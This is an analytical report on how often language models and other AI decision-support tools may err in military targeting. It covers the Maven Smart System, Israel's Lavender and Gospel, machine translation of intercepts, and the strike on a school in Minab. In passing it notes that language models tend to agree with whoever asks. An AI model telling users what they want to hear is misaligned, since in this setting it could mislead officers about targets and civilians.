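# Error-rate thresholds for language models in lethal targeting decisions

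## Where language models enter targeting decisions

Armed forces use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in systems that help officers decide what to strike. The models summarise reports, translate intercepted speech, answer analysts' questions and propose courses of action. Software in this role is called an AI decision support system, which analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations to the person who makes the decision. If that person relies on a faulty summary, the strike may hit the wrong building, so anyone who reviews such a system has to ask how often it is allowed to be wrong and who sets that limit. One possible answer is an error-rate threshold, the highest error rate at which a military may use the system, stated for a named task, population and set of conditions.

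The question already applies to software in daily use. The main American example, the Maven Smart System, had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Four months earlier, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had told a House subcommittee that it had over 50,000 (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, use it (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

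Much less public information is available about Maven's accuracy. Stanley told Congress that AI can sift data "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". His statement gives figures for users, targets struck and time saved, but none for errors. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that Maven become a formal Pentagon programme, and promised in his memo that this would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance. The office that oversees Maven has since become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's order. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the Pentagon to publish more about the office, as its predecessor did.

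### The targeting cycle

Militaries organise strikes through a targeting cycle, the sequence that runs from setting aims to assessing results. The details differ between countries. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condensed American, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases:

1. Commanders set the goals of the campaign.
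2. Staff identify possible targets, build target lists and choose a suitable means of attack for each.
3. Forces carry out the mission: they locate the person or object and strike.
4. Analysts assess what the strike achieved.

In practice the phases overlap, and work often goes back a step.

People make decisions at every stage of targeting. An analyst decides that a shape in an image is a launcher, someone else vets the entry on the target list, and a commander approves the strike. The approval, which is what outsiders tend to picture, comes late. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. By the time a commander looks at a proposed target, other people have already determined most of what the commander will know about it.

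Decision-support software can be used in nearly every phase of targeting. Blanchard and Bruun judged its use for setting overall goals more an aspiration than a reality, and placed current and near-future uses in the other three phases. According to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems*, such software can help staff prioritise targets, compare strike options and assess proportionality, the legal test of whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive against the military advantage. Its use in assessing proportionality matters for an error threshold because a system can identify a target correctly and still mislead the commander about the civilians nearby.

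### Three kinds of software

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by whether their purpose is to describe, predict or recommend. Sorting them by output is more useful for counting errors.

Computer vision produces labels. It examines satellite images or drone video and marks an object as, say, a truck or a person.

Scoring systems produce numbers or rankings. Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme, analysed phone records from Pakistan and scored people by how closely their calls and travel resembled those of terrorist couriers. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that Skynet was probably only one part of how the United States identified targets. Israel's Lavender ranks people similarly, while its Gospel system evaluates buildings and other structures.

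*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes in a survey of military systems that developers advertise language models for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining a changing situation.

Wood and colleagues' main argument is that the three go wrong in different ways. A face-recognition system may match the wrong face, and may do so more often for some ethnic groups. Software that transcribes and summarises radio traffic may flag a harmless local expression as a threat because its training data lacked the dialect. Wood and colleagues also point out that a tool for processing intelligence and a tool for nominating targets can make the same mistake, with the same severity, and differ only in what people do with the output. A reviewer therefore has no good reason to exempt a language model because it "only" summarises, if officers choose targets from its summaries.

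### How the Maven Smart System joins them

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to relieve analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Its engineers expected that computer vision could flag objects of interest. Stanley called this "correct but insufficient", because analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens to use a detection. The Maven Smart System, whose main software contractor is the data company Palantir, puts the work on one map. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2024 the system drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East.

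In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a vision model finds an object in a live feed and draws a yellow box around it. Analysts are responsible for checking such labels. If a user selects the object as a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the user can order the strike and watch the result without leaving the programme. (The ranking that CSIS describes is of strike assets. It is not a ranking of people, as Skynet's was.)

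The language models work on top of all this, through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask questions in plain language, work on documents they upload and build assistants that draw on their organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, and that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, a language-model agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. In that arrangement, the language model works only from another model's report of what the sensors detected, so if the report is wrong, the recommendation will be based on the error.

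Much of this detail comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, so it is better evidence of what the product offers than of what officers do with it during a war. The underlying model also changes. It was Anthropic's Claude in early 2026, including during the US strikes on Iran, but after a contract dispute the Pentagon prepared to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). An error rate measured on Claude would not apply to its replacement.

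Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, said in a podcast interview, Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets. GZERO Media (2026) reported her account that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them.

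Those numbers measure speed, and the sources disagree about whether quality has held up. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Manson thinks the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding. Neither offers a measured error rate, which would be needed to settle the disagreement. The staffing figures give some reason to take Manson's worry seriously. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, so each of the 20 was responsible for far more output than anyone in the older cell.

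### Basic terms for error

To define the basic terms, suppose vision software examines 200 trucks. Twenty carry rocket launchers and are lawful targets, and the rest are civilian. The software marks 25 trucks as targets, and 18 of those carry launchers.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A civilian person or object wrongly marked as a lawful target | Each of the 7 civilian trucks it marked |
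| False negative | A lawful target the system fails to mark | Each of the 2 launchers it passed over |
| Precision | The share of items marked as targets that really are lawful targets | 18 out of 25, or 72% |
| Ground truth | The independently established correct answer | What inspectors find when they open each truck |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong | An analyst has a clear photograph of a water tank on one truck and still confirms the label "launcher" |

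Ground truth is usually the hardest of these to get. If the only record of what a truck carried is the software's own label, nobody can compute the other figures.

According to Lawfare's account of Manson's book, when special operations forces first tried Maven's computer vision, its precision was below 50%, meaning that more than half of its detections were wrong. Yet during a live raid the same software detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. A system can raise many false alarms and still find things that people overlook, so one number cannot describe its accuracy. A correct detection also does not establish that the person detected is a lawful target.

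### Why errors in text are harder to count

The truck arithmetic works because each output is a single label from a fixed list and is either right or wrong. A language model's answer has no such unit to score. Suppose an analyst asks what is known about a warehouse, and the model replies that a transport company owns it, that an armed group has stored rockets there since March, that two intercepted calls mention deliveries, and that drone footage shows no civilians at night. If one of the calls was about a different warehouse, three of the four claims are correct. A tester could score the answer as 75% accurate or as wrong, and would need a rule for choosing before the test began. Some errors also matter more than others, since a mistake about the civilians could get them killed even if a mistake about the owner may change nothing.

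Omissions make scoring even harder. If the files also held a report that a watchman's family sleeps in the building, and the model left it out, every sentence in the answer could be true and the commander would still be misled. A tester who checks only the sentences in the answer will miss the omission.

Language models write equally smooth prose whether or not their facts are right, so the style gives readers little warning of errors. A vision model, by contrast, can attach a confidence score to each object it detects. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US company that advertised a military chatbot for choosing munitions, and cite a 2024 report in The Intercept that the advertised answer was "worthless" as advice on airstrikes. Manson notes that language models also tend to agree with the person asking, so an analyst who asks for confirmation that a warehouse is a rocket store may get a different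 answer from one who asks what the building is for.

Finally, the answer depends on the records supplied. If the armed group left in May and nobody updated the file, a faithful summary will be false. Testers can score the text against the documents or against the actual facts, and the two scores may differ widely. Only the score against the documents measures the language model alone, but accuracy against the facts is what matters for the people in the warehouse.

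### Autonomous weapons and the approval step

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. With decision support, a person still decides whether to attack. Blanchard and Bruun note that a false positive in an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it, whereas a false positive in decision support does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. A system's settings can determine which category it falls into. In the US Patriot air defence system's manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage, while in automatic mode the system engages by itself. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues observe that developers have also begun to advertise language-model systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it.

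Placing a person between a language model's output and a strike does not settle the question of error. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that a human "in the loop" does not guarantee any particular quality of judgement, and that approval can become a formality. Manson said the assurance that a human will always decide "is not sufficient".

Suppose an officer has to approve each of the 25 marked trucks. A careful officer who rejects five of the seven civilian trucks leaves two false positives, while a hurried officer who approves the whole list leaves seven. Both meet the requirement for human approval, so someone has to measure how many errors the officer catches. Neither officer can correct the omission of the two launchers that never reached the list.

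Language models add a further difficulty because the officer's own information may come from the same system. In Maven, one platform can supply the detection, the summary of the evidence and the ranked strike options. An officer who reads only the model's answer about the warehouse has nothing to compare it with. The officer can discover that the second call was about another building by reading the two call transcripts, but only if the officer has access to them and time to read them.

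## The accuracy check reported for Israel's Lavender system

The best-known case of an army acting on a measured accuracy figure comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that Israeli intelligence staff had checked a sample of people marked by Lavender, the army's system for scoring people, and put its accuracy at about 90%, and that the army had then approved its output for wide use. The article, Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with such systems. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of it.

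Lavender is not a language model, but an army could just as easily check a sample of a language model's answers, find 90% of them correct and approve the answers it had not checked.

### What the officers described

Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its developers trained it on data about known members, and it then searched the rest of the population for people with similar features. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote a book that does not name Lavender but gives examples of such features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

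In earlier wars, the officers told Abraham, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer first cross-checked the evidence on each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to extend home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people. At first, staff used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, they manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, found it 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas, and received permission to adopt its lists wholesale. At its peak, the list held 37,000 names.

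From then on, officers did not have to look at the intelligence behind a name. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human". At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch an error only when Lavender had marked a woman. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Hearing a man's voice on the line would not reveal this.

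Two officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked. On several occasions it accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. B. said the limit for junior operatives dropped to five after a week and later rose again. These allowances made each false positive far more harmful, since a strike on a wrongly marked man could also kill a house full of civilians.

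### The military's reply and the other evidence

The Guardian published the IDF's full answer, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom forces may attack. It denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm for each target. The statement contains nothing about a sample check or an accuracy figure.

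Other evidence supports the officers' account of the scoring. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Three people described Lavender's scores to the Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald reprinted. Another intelligence officer described them to the Associated Press (AP) for *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, which ran in the Irish Examiner.

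The check that reportedly found Lavender 90% accurate has much weaker support. The Israeli outlet Ynetnews repeated the figure, but it came from the same officers' testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

Accounts of human review vary. The Post's sources said that vetting a recommended target took between three minutes and five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. It cut this to one at the start of the war, and in some cases soldiers attacked with none. The officers described what they did, while the IDF's reply describes what the directives require, so the reply does not settle the matter.

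The officers also disagree about timing. One told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If that is right, the bombing was ending just as the sample check allowed it to go ahead. Another said that the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's list only some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza.

### What a 90% result could establish

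If the check happened as the officers described, staff sampled only people whom Lavender had already selected, so the result estimates precision and does not measure how many militants the software missed. If that precision held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The estimate is also uncertain because the sample was only several hundred people. With a sample of 300, the true precision could plausibly be between 86% and 93%, which would mean between 2,600 and 5,100 wrong names.

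The officers called the sample random, but none explained how staff drew it. If staff had picked people with thick intelligence files, for example, the check would have overstated Lavender's accuracy for everyone else. It would also help to know whether the analysts could see Lavender's score while they judged each case.

A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the check counted as correct. Abraham describes it in one place as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but writes in another that 10% of the targets were not in Hamas's military wing. These standards differ because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers, who could be affiliated with it without being fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers under a loose use of the term "Hamas operative". If the analysts used the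 same loose definition, they would have counted a wrongly marked rescue worker as correct, and the share of lawful targets would have been below 90%.

The analysts also needed a reliable way to determine who was a militant, and the published accounts do not include their method. If they used the same phone records as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. For example, if a militant gave his phone to his brother, the records would still link it to the militant. One officer said that Gazans changed phones constantly during the war, so this kind of error probably became more common after the check.

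Even a perfect check would have applied only to the cut-off score in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower cut-off because superiors kept shouting for more. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu (2026), +972 has since reported that the pressure came from the highest level of government. When the chief of staff told the cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets in two days, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000.

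Lowering the cut-off adds people whom the software rates as less likely to be militants, and a mostly civilian population contains many such people. Suppose a system marks 10,000 people, 9,000 of them correctly, and a lower cut-off adds another 10,000, of whom 6,000 are militants. Precision falls from 90% to 75%, and the number of people wrongly marked rises from 1,000 to 5,000. None of the officers described a new check after the cut-off changed.

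### From a name to a house

The sample tested whether Lavender had identified the right person. The army used other software to locate him for a strike. Programs including one called Where's Daddy? tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home.

The bomb could fall hours after a target was located at home. One officer told Abraham of a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., by which time the man had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were inside. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the intended target was absent. Lavender may have identified all these men correctly, in which case a check of its accuracy would not count the strikes as errors. If 90% of the names are correct and 80% of those men (an invented figure) are at home when the bomb lands, only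 72% of strikes hit a militant.

The army also used software to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. According to the officers, the program took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half had left, a house of ten counted as five, even if relatives had moved in. A soldier described to the Post a similar tool that counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and showed green if a building appeared to be at most 25% occupied. The tool could not count young children, because they do not carry phones.

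In earlier wars, after a strike on a senior commander, staff checked whether he had died and how many civilians had died with him. The officers said the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time. This removed the most direct way to check whether the 90% figure still held.

### Arguments for and against relying on the figure

Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior fighter and has to accept a margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is reasonable, since grief and anger also cause errors. But to support it, the army would need a human baseline, the error rate of trained people doing the same task without the system, and no such figure for Lavender is public.

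The IDF holds that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and that commanders assess proportionality on what they know before a strike, not on its results. Few lawyers would dispute either rule in general. The dispute is about how the army decided who was a member, and whether a 20-second check can satisfy the legal duty to verify a target.

Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak analysed Lavender and concluded that it violates international humanitarian law (*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2024) more cautiously found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked violations. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally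 defensible decisions.

Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that Western militaries must adopt AI to keep up with rivals such as China, but he doubts that it has improved the quality of targeting. He told the AP that before these systems, up to 20 people needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike.

### Gospel

Gospel, Lavender's counterpart for buildings and other structures, combines the output of many algorithms that process intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the army's bank of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day. The IDF announced in November 2023 that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets.

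The military claims that Gospel reduces civilian casualties, but critics cited in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call this claim unproven at best. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the system had data on what was a target but none on what was not, because analysts had discarded the cases they rejected. Without such cases, developers cannot easily train a system to recognise a harmless building or test whether it does.

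### Language models and translation tools

The Israeli military also uses language software to process the conversations it intercepts. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, reported for the AP that the military's use of the two companies' AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the October attack. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An intelligence officer said staff used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls and messages, and could cross-check the results with Israel's own targeting systems.

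OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription model, can make up text that nobody spoke. The company data that the AP saw do not show which OpenAI models the military used, so this is a reason for concern but not evidence of a wrongful strike. The officers' testimony is more direct. One said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, and that the system had misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants.

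The IDF requires an Arabic-speaking officer to review any translated call used to identify a target. But Mednick and colleagues report that an officer has to take an extra step to hear the original audio or see a translated transcript. An officer in a hurry could easily skip that step.

Tracing a death to the software is difficult. In November 2023, an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon hit a family's car and killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had probably pinpointed a residence that the car later left, and that the error could have occurred at any stage. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

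Two of the Post's sources said an internal audit found that one language-processing tool's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's would have been. Former military leaders said an audit also found that tools failed on key Arabic slang. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell the two uses apart. Senior commanders did not know whether a finding in their reports came from an algorithm or a person.

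Unit 8200 has also built a large language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025, reports that the unit trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted Palestinian conversations. Existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. The unit wanted a system that could answer questions about specific individuals. It was still training the model in late 2024, when it was unclear whether anyone had used it. Smaller models were already translating conversations into Hebrew so that commanders in the West Bank could choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic.

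A month later, Al-Quds (2025) reported officers as saying that an Arabic chatbot sped up research considerably but missed some modern slang and occasionally gave wrong answers, such as pictures of pipes instead of guns. One officer said that colleagues who knew the dialects had to review and correct its work. Unit 8200 may now have fewer such people because, according to the Post, it cut Arabic specialists as it hired more engineers.

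## Maven, language models and the US strikes on Iran

Nobody has published a sample check of Maven's output like the one Israeli officers described for Lavender. The existing accuracy figures date from 2024 or earlier and measure Maven's computer vision, not the language models that now work on top of it.

### Published accuracy figures

The Kyiv Independent relays the best-known numbers, which come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. Soldiers working with various kinds of imagery correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and only 30% for Maven in snow. Maven's accuracy can also drop below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm in war.

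Older figures vary even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book on Maven puts the first models' accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%. Both accounts may be right, because a model that does well over one landscape can fail over another. Testers use the term distribution shift when the cases a system meets in use differ from those it was tested on.

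The comparison with soldiers also gives no information about false positives, such as tractors marked as tanks, and those are the errors that matter for civilians.

No newer figure appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the image models, says on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven has improved accuracy "to meet or exceed human" performance, but it gives no measurement there. MeriTalk reports that the agency has drawn up its first criteria for accrediting the accuracy and reliability of such models. No scores under those criteria have been published so far.

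### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

In November 2026, Airwars and the American news site The Intercept approached the question differently, by counting casualties. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) compared the strikes that Airwars had recorded in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the last row is calculated from them.

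| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, but that rise is less certain, because 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, and a gap this size between two such groups could arise by chance.

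Three other changes could each have raised the toll without Maven. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule that forces had to be nearly certain before a strike that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. The looser rule took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes made under it.

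A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of changes that happened so close together, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. He mainly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Intercept published this conclusion under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It is a fair answer to officials who say Maven did help, but the same data do not show that Maven made individual strikes worse. Maven may have raised total civilian deaths by helping forces find more targets, which was one of its purposes.

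An analyst would measure the effect by comparing strikes planned with Maven to similar strikes planned without it, in the same months and under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped identify them. The military later acknowledged killing a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

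Shabibi also recounts a strike in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven's detection would still count as correct in a detection test, because there was a vehicle.

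### The scale of the strikes on Iran

The US military used Maven much more heavily after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. According to Reuters reporting cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), Maven supported almost all of those strikes.

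A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had compiled many of the targets long before the war, so that average does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one. Even with a 1% error rate, about 130 of 13,000 strikes would hit the wrong place.

### What Claude did inside Maven

Reporters disagree about Claude's role in choosing these targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare describes a combined system, in place since late 2024, that lets commanders generate target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

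Others describe a smaller role for Claude. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven, and that language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. Manson has also said that language models do not find the targets. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, complains that the public argued for weeks about whether Claude had picked a school, when the targeting ran on Maven and "nobody was arguing about Maven".

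Some of the disagreement between these accounts may be a difference in wording. If a model sorts a list of known sites and explains why each one matters, one reporter might call that "suggesting targets" and another "summarising documents". None of the accounts includes the model's instructions or outputs, which would settle the question. It is also not publicly known whether Claude ever processed the record of the school that Baker wrote about.

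### How a school in Minab became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once belonged to the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image shows bright murals, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the site as a Guard facility.

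In 2019, an American analyst recorded the changes in a tool that had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites a US official who told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

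The most detailed account of what followed is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidate targets, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

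Several checks could have caught the mistake. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, but a former official told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting the Minab target.

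Human reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a launch, Albergotti reports. If something seems odd, they can have computer vision compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has said whether they ran that comparison here, and a reviewer who saw only the old imagery would have had little reason to request it. The civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut sharply, did not review the site before the launch.

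Under US doctrine, a commander then decides whether to strike. The published accounts do not identify who approved this target or what that person saw. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). His view fits Bloomberg's description of Maven as informing a human decision.

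On the morning of 28 February, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. US missiles hit the school while some children were still waiting. UN investigators concluded that there were two strikes a short time apart. The second hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026).

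There is no final death toll. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN investigators' September report gives a toll of at least 156. In March, their chair had spoken of more than 168, according to UN News (2026). Iranian state media gave the same number. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Iranian officials later said the strike killed more than 175 people.

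### Human error and reliance on Maven

In March, officials and former officials mostly blamed people. The New York Times quoted officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images and had missed, or failed to record, public information about the school that an ordinary internet search could have found.

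Bloomberg's sources did not dispute that the intelligence was bad and the imagery old. They said some people at Central Command had also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. Torpey notes that it is unclear why they expected this.

These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and other people then trusted software to catch it. The September account deserves more weight on the second point, because its sources had taken part in the review, whereas Albergotti relied on former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the review is secret.

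The officials describe something close to automation bias, but the contrary evidence was on the internet and in another government system, and the people building the target list may never have opened either. They seem to have assumed from the absence of a warning that somebody, or something, had checked. Giving officers a wrong recommendation along with the evidence against it would not test for this habit, because the tester would also need to see whether they look for evidence themselves.

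Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. Palantir may well be right about that division of duties. But if some users believed that Maven checked for old records, and Palantir believed that this was the government's job, the records could easily go unchecked.

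After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that such a check was technically possible, at least in part. But nobody can say how far officers should rely on the features without knowing how many bad records they miss. If they miss many, they could strengthen the expectation that failed at Minab.

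Some targeting experts want more automation, such as a program that compares each entry with public sources like Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. Such a program would probably have found the school in this case. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also called targeting a moribund career field, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

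### The UN findings and the unpublished Pentagon report

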